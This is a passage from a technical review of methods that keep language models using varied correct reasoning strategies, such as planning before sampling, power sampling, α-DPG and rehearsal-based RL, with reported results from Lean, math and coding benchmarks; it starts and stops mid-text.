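Every prover did worse on a random rewriting than on the original. Pooling made up for this loss in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and, with certified rewritings, in Goedel-Prover-DPO, but did not help Goedel-Prover-SFT.

The two Goedel provers make a closer comparison than any of Burton's, because Lin and colleagues made the DPO version by further training the SFT version with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning. They also found that their DPO and reinforcement learning versions gained less from extra attempts. Together, these results suggest that training after the supervised stage may make a prover repeat itself more and gain more from a change of starting point. The evidence is thin, because the DPO version's gain is about two theorems, and it lost about five with the generated rewritings.

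Pooling helped far more on a set of inequalities transformed to test robustness. With 64 attempts, it raised the share that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved from 37.3% to 45.5%, but on the untransformed versions the share fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. The method seems most useful when a theorem is stated in an unfamiliar form, and it wastes some attempts when the form already suits the model.

In some cases the model failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten one, so it could already prove the theorem. It may not have used a new strategy, since a more familiar statement may just make the usual one easier to carry out. Olejniczak and colleagues measured success rates, not the variety of the proofs.

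### Letting failed attempts change the prompt

A fixed schedule doesn't depend on the theorem or on earlier failures. Burton proposes learning which openings to suggest for each theorem. Xin and colleagues instead use the errors that Lean reports. They cut a failed proof at its first error, keep the valid part and prompt the model to continue from there, with the current proof state included. A tree search decides which partial proof to extend next and rewards attempts that reach new proof states. Because the reward depends on the proof state, two differently worded steps with the same effect count as one. With 102,400 attempts, the search proved 62.7% of the theorems, compared with 60.2% for independent sampling and 61.1% for a search without the reward for new states.

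Newer provers rely less on repeated attempts without feedback. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) proves 88.1% of the miniF2F test theorems with 32 attempts, and 90.4% when it can correct its proofs using Lean's feedback. *h1* (2026) describes general-purpose models that adjust their proofs and change approach in a simple loop. Even on open research problems, extending one such attempt can be more efficient than starting again.

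## Choosing a strategy before sampling a solution

The Lean experiments used the same schedule of opening tactics for every theorem. A more flexible method is to have a model propose strategies for the given problem and then write solutions that follow each one. The proposals can be short hints, named theorems or full plans, and one model can write them for another.

### When planning first helps

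Ordinary sampling already mixes strategies. If a model uses strategy z with probability r(z) and succeeds with it at a rate s(z), each attempt succeeds with probability

p = Σ r(z) s(z).

Training can make r(z) very small for the only strategy that works. Planning first replaces these probabilities with an allocation the user chooses, such as an even split over several plans. In the earlier example, only strategy C can solve problem 2, and the trained model hardly ever picks it. With 63 independent attempts, the chance of solving the problem is about 1%, but with 21 attempts for each of the three strategies, it is 99%.

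Splitting attempts evenly among plans wastes many of them when the model cannot carry out most of the plans. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) shows that, for the same total number of attempts, planning first is more likely to solve the problem than independent sampling exactly when the average of −log(1 − s) over the plans is above −log(1 − p), where s is a plan's success rate per attempt and p is the success rate of an independent attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, then proposes ten plans, one with a success rate of 20% and nine that it cannot carry out. With sixty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%, but with six attempts per plan it is only 74%.

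How often a strategy appears in solutions poorly predicts whether a model can carry it out. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested two small reasoning models by giving them one strategy at a time as guidance. Models use prime factorisation and similar triangles less often than people do, but these strategies were more reliable as guidance when they came from human solutions.

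Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, proved that splitting attempts equally between two strategies beats letting the model choose at random, even if the model has no overall preference between them. The size of the benefit depends on how much the model varies its strategy across attempts at the same problem. Suppose one strategy works 10% of the time and the other never does. With 64 attempts, an equal split succeeds 96.6% of the time, and a model that picks at random for every attempt succeeds 96.2% of the time. A model that settles on one strategy per problem, and picks the wrong one for half of the problems, succeeds 50% of the time.

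Wu and colleagues found this last kind of behaviour in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their training solutions used either depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before backing up, or breadth-first search, which checks all the options at each step before going on to the next. On many puzzles, the trained models almost always used the same search, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Training a separate model for each search and splitting the attempts between them raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one search handles well. They preferred training to prompting because models often fail to follow instructions to use a strategy to which they assign low probability.

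### A small model that suggests concepts to a larger one

Labiad and colleagues first retested GuidedSampling, an earlier method in which one model proposes concepts one at a time and another model uses them to answer. The original baseline used a top-p of 0.5, which excludes most unlikely tokens. When they raised top-p to 0.95 and the temperature from 0.8 to 1, GuidedSampling did slightly worse than independent sampling on MATH500 in 24 of 25 combinations of model sizes. GuidedSampling also produced only about one concept per problem.

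Their own version asks for up to ten concepts in a single pass, so the model can avoid repeating what it has already listed. However, different concepts are not always different strategies. For a problem about drawing beads from a bag and replacing them, the example list includes a tree diagram, step-by-step transition probabilities and a Markov chain, which all lead to much the same calculation.

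The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write concepts for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights they left unchanged. For each training problem, the small model writes eight lists. The large model writes 128 answers per list, split evenly among the concepts, and a judge compares the final answers with the reference. Every concept in a list shares one reward, and the small model learns from the eight rewards with a variant of GRPO.

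They tried two rewards. *Max-of-max* is 1 if any of the 128 answers is correct. *Max-of-mean* is the success rate of the best concept in the list, so it can separate lists that max-of-max scores equally. For example, if one list yields a single correct answer and another has a concept that works in 6 of 12 attempts, both get 1 under max-of-max, but under max-of-mean the first gets about 0.08 and the second gets 0.5.

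The main test used 1,000 problems from the DeepMath collection that the 32B model had failed in all 128 attempts. A new batch of attempts still solved 19% of them, because the success rates were low but not zero. The table also includes problems from Omni-MATH 2, which the researchers filtered in the same way but did not use for training.

| Source of concepts | DeepMath, pass@1 | DeepMath, pass@128 | Omni-MATH 2, pass@128 |
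|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent sampling) | 0.2% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Ten fixed general hints | 0.3% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Untrained 7B model | 0.8% | 28.9% | 15.0% |
| Untrained 32B model | 0.8% | 33.8% | 15.3% |
| 7B model, max-of-max | 1.5% | 35.3% | 15.3% |
| 7B model, max-of-mean | 2.2% | 39.2% | 18.6% |

Concepts written for other problems gave a pass@128 of 23.9%, so about 15 of the 20 points gained on DeepMath depend on concepts that fit the problem. Variety also matters, since using all 128 attempts on one randomly chosen concept solved 22.7% of the problems, compared with 39.8% for ten concepts. Leaked answers cannot explain much of the gain, because only 0.44% of the concepts contained the correct answer. Max-of-mean's advantage was mostly speed, as max-of-max caught up after about 300 training steps.

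The test set favours the method because it includes only problems where ordinary attempts nearly always fail. Labiad and colleagues expect little benefit on problems the model already solves fairly often.

They also used the same reinforcement learning to train the 7B model to answer by itself. It solved 16.3% of the DeepMath problems with one attempt, compared with 2.2% for the 32B model with trained concepts, but it reached only 24.7% with 128 attempts. The trained concepts do better than direct training only when many attempts are allowed.

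The trained 7B model's concepts also helped Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another family. They raised its pass@128 on the DeepMath problems from 26.2% to 34.3%, while Llama's own concepts raised it to 28.9%. The 7B model's concepts gave 31.3% before training, so training accounts for about three of the eight points gained. On Omni-MATH 2, the trained model's concepts raised pass@128 from 12.5% to only 14.0%.

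These budgets include the answers but not the concept list. The researchers estimate that writing the list takes about a quarter of the computation of one 32B answer, or 0.2% of a budget of 128, so leaving it out barely affects pass@128. Training takes much more computation. With 64 problems per step, 200 steps require about 13 million answers from the large model, the same number as 128 answers for each of 100,000 problems.

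### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers at once and a probability for each. A typical prompt requests five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, or only responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a model trained to favour one typical joke will repeat it when asked for a single joke, but that its most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

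Their explanation of the original narrowing concerns preference tuning. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text even when two answers are equally correct. If the reward therefore includes a term a × log π_base(y), the target distribution derived earlier becomes proportional to

π_base(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β),

where R_true is the answer's quality without this preference. With a equal to β, a 9-to-1 ratio between two equally good answers becomes 81 to 1. A checker that marks answers right or wrong has no such preference, so this cause doesn't apply to RLVR.

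Verbalized Sampling produced creative writing that was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing from direct prompting, as measured by embedding distance. On poems, a preference-tuned 70-billion-parameter model kept about two-thirds of its base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 24% with direct prompting.

It is less clear that stating the probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers to compare Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the correct ones with probabilities and 92.4% without, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without. Zhang and colleagues did find an advantage when they used each method to write mathematics questions for training other models. Those models' average accuracy was 36.1% with Verbalized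 Sampling and 34.3% with plain lists. Most of the benefit probably comes from writing the answers in one list, where the model can take its earlier answers into account.

### Training on solutions that follow different approaches

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) applies Verbalized Sampling to approaches rather than whole answers. A model lists several approaches with probabilities, then solves the problem separately with each. The model is prompted to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself, so that the solutions can serve as training examples for the original problem. In a second method, GROOT, the model builds a tree of the decisions a solution involves and picks different paths through it.

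They tested both on programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved in at most 2 of 64 attempts. With four solutions per problem, GROOT solved 155 of 1,833 training problems, while independent sampling solved 42, or 60 at a temperature of 1.5. Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent sampling would need about 26 solutions per problem to match GROOT, assuming that the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Growth normally slows, so their figures imply that at most about 22 would be enough.

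They fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions from each method and then applied reinforcement learning with MaxRL, which divides each reward by the group's average and so gives hard problems more weight than GRPO does. The table gives pass@64 on hard problems from Cobalt, the collection they trained on, and the average for two other collections.

| Data for fine-tuning | Cobalt, before RL | Cobalt, after RL | Other collections, before RL | Other collections, after RL |
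|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 29.3% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Independent samples | 19.8% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| GROOT | 30.5% | 39.0% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 30.2% | 37.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% |

Varied data gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, but the advantage shrank during training. On Cobalt, it fell from about 10 points over independent samples to between 1 and 2.5. On the other collections, the model trained on Verbalized Sampling data lost some coverage during reinforcement learning but stayed ahead of the models trained without varied data. With a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, all starting points led to similar final results, and varied data only made training faster.

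Even incorrect solutions from Verbalized Sampling were useful training data. Before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned only on these solutions reached 14.8% on the other collections, while a model fine-tuned on the correct answers among 64 independent samples per problem at the higher temperature reached 7.9%. Gurung and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the solutions. But the solutions also all begin with an explicit plan, so the model may have learned to plan before writing code. Training on several solutions that follow the same plan would separate the two explanations. The sample budgets don't include the extra call that lists the approaches, but this matters little because the independent baseline used 16 times as many samples.

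*PRISM* (2026) also prepares a model before reinforcement learning, by giving it a control that selects among several correct modes. In mathematics and coding, models prepared this way kept diversity during reinforcement learning that models given ordinary fine-tuning lost.

### Recovering the strategy as a hidden variable

Listing strategies in words works only if the model can name them. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) instead tries to recover the strategy as a hidden variable z from the model's own answers. A *router* samples a value of z given the problem, and a *generator* writes an answer given the problem and z. The answers, averaged over z, should have the same distribution as the original model's. A user could then spread attempts evenly over the values of z instead of sampling them from the router.

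The standard training objective does not achieve this, because the generator can produce answers without using z. During training, an additional network infers z from a problem and a finished answer. The objective adds the generator's prediction loss to the KL divergence between the inferred distribution over z and the router's. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often. If z identifies the strategy used in each answer, the prediction loss falls by log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence rises by the same amount. The total is then the same as when z has no effect. Training starts near that point because the pretrained generator already predicts the answers without z.

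Altabaa and Lafferty change the prediction loss so that using z reduces it by more than the penalty for using z. They express the loss as a fraction of the original model's loss and give more weight to tokens with high *surprisal*, the negative log of the probability that the original model gave them. For example, the first token of a 500-token answer might determine the strategy and have a surprisal of 0.69, while the other tokens have 0.01 each. Knowing the strategy would then remove 12% of the unweighted loss, but 91% of the loss if each token is weighted in proportion to its surprisal.

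They tested this on six kinds of synthetic task, including sorting, pathfinding and multi-digit addition, where a program can identify the strategy. Models trained with the standard objective still solved the tasks, but their strategy was only weakly related to z. With the new objective, a given value of z tended to produce the same strategy across problems of one kind. Giving more weight to unsurprising tokens weakened this link.

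The method may work less well on ordinary mathematical writing, where surprisal, like token entropy, often reflects wording. Altabaa and Lafferty leave open-ended reasoning and the use of z to guide reinforcement learning to future work.

### Sharpening the base model without strategy labels

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from the base model with probability proportional to π_base(y)^α, where α is greater than 1, so answers to which the model already assigns high probability become much more likely. Their method uses no plans, labels or further training.

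A low temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one answer begins with token a and has a probability of 0.4, while three answers begin with token b and have a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler starts with b 69% of the time. With α = 2 applied to whole answers, the answer beginning with a has a weight of 0.16 and the other three have 0.04 each, so the sampler starts with a 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore avoids opening tokens that are likely only because they lead to many individually unlikely answers.

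Sampling from this distribution directly would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

1. Write the next 192 tokens with the base model at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, [π_base(new)^α q(old)] / [π_base(old)^α q(new)]), where q is the probability of producing that version by such a rewrite. Otherwise keep the old one.
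4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the answer is complete.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4. HumanEval is the set of programming problems used to test Codex, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
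| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampler came close to GRPO without any training, but lowering the temperature alone gave 19 points of the sampler's 25-point gain on MATH500. The sampler scored higher on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but the model it was compared with had been trained with GRPO only on mathematics.

On MATH500, the sampler's pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. It was also higher than the base model's until the two converged at large k. The sharpened distribution does not guarantee such varied samples. With α = 4, it turns a 9-to-1 ratio between two correct answers into 6,561 to 1, whereas the target of KL-penalised training keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. Ten rewrites per block may be too few to reach the sharpened distribution, in which case the samples would be more varied than the formula implies.

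Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, where its answers average 679 tokens. The multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings, a 6,200-token answer would take about 81 times as many. Comparing pass@k at equal numbers of finished answers therefore favours the sampler. On MATH500, a user with a checker could draw about nine ordinary answers with the tokens needed for one sharpened answer, so the method is most useful where no checker exists.

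Later samplers need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many candidate answers in parallel and is 7 to 40 times as fast, with accuracy at least as high in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that takes less computation. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) aims for more variety by running two chains of rewrites, one with a low α to explore and one with a high α to refine, and occasionally swapping their answers.

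## Training towards the base model's correct answers

Sharpening a base model's distribution exaggerates the imbalance among its correct answers, whereas filtering removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Suppose a base model solves a problem with strategy A in 15% of its answers, B in 4% and C in 1%, and gets the other 80% wrong. Dividing the three correct shares by their total, 20%, gives a filtered target of 75% A, 20% B and 5% C.

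RLVR with a small KL penalty has nearly the same target, but it minimizes reverse KL. For a policy that always uses A, and always correctly, the reverse KL to the filtered target is only −log 0.75 = 0.29 nats. The forward KL is infinite because the policy never uses B or C, which have nonzero probability under the target.

The figure of 0.29 holds only for a policy that is never wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that reverse KL to this target is infinite for any standard language model, so training needs either a softened target or another divergence.

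Kruszewski and colleagues chose another divergence. They use the *α-divergence*, which approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1:

D = (1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)),

where p is the filtered target. To see what α controls, compare the policy that always uses A correctly with a varied policy that uses A, B and C in the target's proportions but sometimes gives wrong answers. The two are equally far from the target when the varied policy has an accuracy of 0.75^((1−α)/α).

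| α | Accuracy at which the varied policy is equally far from the target |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 97% |
| 0.999 | 99.97% |

At α = 0.25, a policy that varies its strategies and is right half the time is closer to the target than one that is always right but uses a single strategy. The single-strategy policy is closer at α = 0.999, even if the varied policy is wrong only once in 1,000 answers.

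### How α-DPG scores an answer

The training method is called α-DPG, after an older family of algorithms known as distributional policy gradients. For each problem, one update works as follows:

1. Draw four answers from the current model and check them.
2. Estimate Z, the share of the base model's answers that are correct. Each correct answer counts as its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model, each wrong answer counts as zero, and Z is the average of the four.
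3. Divide each answer's target probability by its current probability. For a correct answer, the target probability is π_base(y)/Z. For a wrong one, it is zero.
4. Convert this ratio into a *pseudo-reward*, ratio^(1−α) − 1, and clip it at 10.
5. Subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other three answers, and use the result as the advantage.

At the start of training, the current model is the base model, so every correct answer has the same ratio, 1/Z, which is 5 in the example. The ratios differ only once the model drifts from the base model. Suppose A has risen to 50% and C has fallen to 0.5%. The ratio for A is then 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and the ratio for C is 0.05/0.005 = 10. The table gives the pseudo-rewards at this stage and at a later stage, when A has reached 90%.

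| Answer | Ratio | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, using C at 0.5% | 10 | 9 | 4.62 | 2.16 | 0.002 |
| Correct, using A at 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| Correct, using A at 90% | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.0002 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.25, the reward for a correct answer that uses C is 13 times the reward for one that uses A at 50%. At α = 0.999, all correct answers get a reward of almost exactly 0 and wrong ones get −1. This is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus 1, which has the same effect in training because step 5 removes any constant.

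The baseline can make a common correct answer's advantage negative. If a group contains one answer with C, one with A at 50% and two wrong answers, the advantages at α = 0.25 are about +5.2, −0.5, −2.3 and −2.3. Because the ratios of correct answers may differ, the method can also learn from a group whose answers are all correct, which GRPO cannot. A group whose answers are all wrong still gives no update.

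This scoring counteracts the drift towards the leading strategy. In the simple model where every outcome has its own logit, exact forward-KL training changes each logit at a rate equal to the outcome's target probability minus its current probability. A's logit therefore rises while A's probability is below 75% and falls while it is above. Under the plain average reward, A's lead keeps growing as long as the model makes mistakes.

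The ratio is much noisier in a language model because it is computed from the probabilities of whole texts. A 1% change in the probability of each of 300 tokens changes the ratio by a factor of about 20. An answer can therefore look rare because of its wording even if its strategy is common.

Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z from the same four answers that they scored, which causes another problem. If any answer is correct, the four ratios average exactly 1, so none can exceed 4. A lone correct answer gets a ratio of 4 whether its strategy is common or rare. The clip at 10 should then never apply, yet they report that training is unstable without clipping when α is about 0.5 or lower. The implementation may therefore differ somewhat from the formula. They also tried computing Z in advance from 128 base-model answers, which allows larger ratios, but found no clear advantage.

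### Results in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG in the Lean experiment described earlier, which starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. They trained the model on the roughly 10,000 problems about three times, then allowed it 256 attempts at each of the 200 held-out problems, at a temperature of 1.

They compared α-DPG with GRPO, with and without a strong KL penalty, and with three other policy-gradient methods. They also included two methods that change the reward. The one from *Rewarding the Unlikely* gives extra credit to improbable correct proofs, and the other trains directly on pass@k. The table includes the entropy of the tactics and of the *premises*, the existing lemmas and theorems that a proof uses.

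| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 | 4.27 |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
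| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |

Changing α moved the model between the two extremes, as the theory predicts. With α at 0.999, its results were close to GRPO's. With α at 0.25, it solved 15 more of the 200 problems than GRPO within 256 attempts, but its pass@1 was lower.

α-DPG's lead over other methods that protect coverage is much smaller. At α = 0.25, it solved three more problems than GRPO with a strong penalty and two more than pass@k training. At α = 0.9, it did about as well as the method in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. Results at neighbouring values of α can differ by more than this. Pass@256 was 86.0% at α = 0.96 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, a gap of nine problems. The experiment supports using α to trade first-attempt accuracy for coverage, but it does not show that α-DPG does this better than changing the reward does.

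GRPO made many medium and hard problems easy, meaning that at least 80% of attempts succeeded, but it made some solvable problems unsolvable, meaning that all 256 attempts failed. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. The overall scores imply that about seven others became solvable, but chance could easily explain the difference between three and seven. GRPO with a strong penalty also made only three problems unsolvable.

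The fall in tactic variety is large. An entropy of 2.81 is equivalent to about 17 equally common tactics, and 1.64 to about five. With α = 0.25, the equivalent number is 14. On one test problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The entropies include both failed and successful attempts, so GRPO's higher accuracy may explain part of its drop in entropy. Two proofs can also use different tactics but follow the same strategy.

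All of these models stayed well below the filtered target's pass@1 of about 86%, so the results are better evidence of how each divergence guides a short training run than of where training would converge. They also come from one task and one starting model. Kruszewski and colleagues leave tests on code generation and larger model families to future work.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* is an older and simpler way to approach the filtered target. It trains the model to imitate the base model's correct answers, which minimises forward KL to the target. Kruszewski and colleagues show that α-DPG at α = 0 has the same gradient but samples answers from the current model rather than the base model.

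This difference matters on hard problems. If the base model is right once in 100 attempts, each accepted answer takes 100 draws on average. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also discusses this weakness. As α-DPG raises the success rate, its later batches contain more correct answers. It also keeps drawing new answers instead of reusing a fixed pool, which a model can memorise.

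Imitating every accepted answer also favours easy problems. A problem that the base model solves half the time supplies 50 times as many examples as one it solves 1% of the time. Dividing each answer's weight by the problem's success rate can correct this. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective with roughly this weighting, but keeps only problems with at least four correct answers out of 16, which excludes the hardest ones.

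*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested RAFT, which repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. RAFT's accuracy was competitive with GRPO's and PPO's. The study traced GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts on which every answer was wrong, rather than to how it rescales rewards.

After the first round, RAFT filters the current model's answers instead of the base model's. Exact filtering would still preserve the ratios between correct answers, so it has no built-in drift towards the most common strategy. But each round uses a limited sample, so a rare strategy can disappear by chance. This fits with *Echo Chamber*, which reports a mild shift in format under expert iteration, a similar method.

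*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that a low imitation loss does not guarantee a high penalised reward when the model cannot represent the target, because the two depend on different directions of the KL divergence.

### Rehearsing problems the model already solves

DPH-RL combines reinforcement learning with imitation and divides the problems between them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, draw eight answers per problem from the starting model before training. Problems it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The model trains on the exploration set by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, it is penalized for moving away from the starting model's stored answers. DPH-F uses forward KL for this penalty, and DPH-JS uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

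A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why this division makes sense. If the starting model is right with probability q and the trained model with probability z, the forward KL between them is

KL(q ‖ z) + q × KL among correct answers + (1 − q) × KL among wrong answers.

The first term depends only on how often each model is right, and it penalises any change in accuracy, including an improvement. Only the middle term helps preserve variety among correct answers. On problems where q is close to 1, the middle term has most of the weight and there is little accuracy left to gain. DPH-RL also stores only correct answers for rehearsal, so on these problems DPH-F is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

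Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for questions from BIRD. They tested it on separate BIRD questions and on Spider, another set of database questions. For the single attempt, the model always took the most likely token at each step.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
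| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-F | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

DPH-RL lost less coverage than GRPO, but pass@16 still fell below the starting model's on both sets. On BIRD, DPH-F did no better than the reverse-KL penalty, but it did better on questions unlike the training data. On six mathematics benchmarks, the starting model's average pass@k (with k from 8 to 64) was 60.4%. After query training, the average was 48.5% with the reverse-KL penalty and 61.0% with DPH-F.

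This comparison changes more than the divergence, because the reverse-KL penalty applied to every problem, while DPH-RL excluded the mastered problems from reinforcement learning. The results for DPH-JS with a very weak penalty help separate the two effects. On BIRD, its pass@16 was 68.1%, about the same as the 69.0% for DAPO on all the problems, so removing the mastered problems did not help by itself. On Spider, its pass@16 was 80.8%, compared with 76.7% for DAPO, so the removal probably contributed some of the benefit there. Raising the penalty to its usual strength added more than three points on both datasets.

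The choice of rehearsal problems also affects the balance between accuracy and coverage. With rehearsal limited to the 692 problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, DPH-JS scored 61.4% on BIRD with one attempt and 73.5% with 16. With rehearsal and reinforcement learning both applied to all 8,958 problems, it scored 57.4% and 76.6%. Only this setting raised the Llama model's pass@16 on BIRD above the starting model's.

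In mathematics, the benefit depended on the model. Average pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO and to 70.7% with DPH-JS. For Llama, it fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO but only to 54.2% with DPH-JS.

Li and colleagues also tested variety more directly. They built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it further, and then counted the styles in 32 answers per question. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers ended up in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix. The researchers identified each style by how the answer began, so the test shows that forward KL can preserve variety in presentation, but not necessarily in strategy.

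### Matching rewards within a group

DMPO bases its target on rewards rather than on the base model. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers to a problem and give each a target share proportional to exp(R/α), where α is a temperature, unrelated to the α in α-DPG. Answers with equal rewards get equal shares, even if the base model strongly favours one of them. The method adds the mean squared difference between these target shares and those of the model being trained to the GRPO loss. The researchers chose squared error as a substitute for forward KL because the gradient of squared error stays bounded when an answer becomes very unlikely.

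The target gives each correct answer equal weight, so a strategy's share depends on how many correct answers use it. If three of the eight answers are correct and two of those use strategy A, then A gets two-thirds of the share given to correct answers. A strategy that none of the eight answers uses gets no share.

DMPO also understates imbalances in the model's own shares, because it averages the log-probability over the tokens before computing them, to avoid penalising long answers. For two 400-token answers, a 9-to-1 ratio in total probability becomes a ratio of about 1.006 to 1, so the matching term barely reflects the imbalance it should correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, the term probably acts mostly as an extra push towards correct answers and away from wrong ones. In an ablation consistent with this, a model trained with the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the main visual benchmark,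 compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

The full method did better than either part. The benchmarks are optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through several cities, and the *quality ratio* compares each solution with one from a standard algorithm. DMPO raised this ratio from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

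These are mainly gains in quality, and the evidence for greater variety is indirect. When the researchers kept the best of 16 solutions, DMPO reached a quality ratio of 58.3% and GRPO 51.9%, although both found a valid solution at least 96% of the time. Either more varied solutions or better ones would produce this pattern. The researchers interpret DMPO's lower token entropy relative to GRPO as more structured variety, but they did not count strategies.

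*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets a target over a group of answers and fits it with either forward or reverse KL. This allows a closer comparison of the two divergences than DMPO, which uses squared error.

### When the base model's proportions are the problem

Filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/Z, where Z is the base model's probability of answering correctly. If the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, each correct strategy becomes five times as common. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, the factor is only 1.11, so a strategy used in one answer in 1,000 stays almost as rare.

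This imbalance can reduce coverage because trained models fall short of the filtered target and apply what they learn to new problems. A strategy that is rare on the training problems will probably be rare on a similar-looking problem that needs it, and filtering does not specifically make it more likely. If a model matched the target on every problem, the imbalance would not reduce coverage, because every answer would be right.

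*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) changes the proportions of strategies before training. Its method, DRY-SFT, has a model write several solutions to a problem, with its earlier solutions in the prompt so that it can avoid repeating them. Fine-tuning on these solutions makes the model's answers to an ordinary prompt more varied. On three coding benchmarks, this raised coverage at 100 or more attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points over the base model. The gains tended to be larger for base models whose solutions already varied more in structure, so the method still depends on the range of strategies a model can produce when prompted to vary them.

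## Changing the reward so that rarer correct strategies survive

Developers can also protect rare strategies during training by changing what they reward. Some methods give a larger reward to a correct answer that is rare among the correct ones. Others reward a whole batch of attempts if it contains at least one success.

If a group of eight rollouts has five correct answers using strategy A, one correct answer using strategy B and two wrong answers, plain GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantages of A's five answers total +2.89, while B's single answer has +0.58. In the simple model where each strategy has its own logit, the log-ratio of A to B grows in proportion to the difference between these totals, which is 2.31.

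### Dividing the reward by frequency

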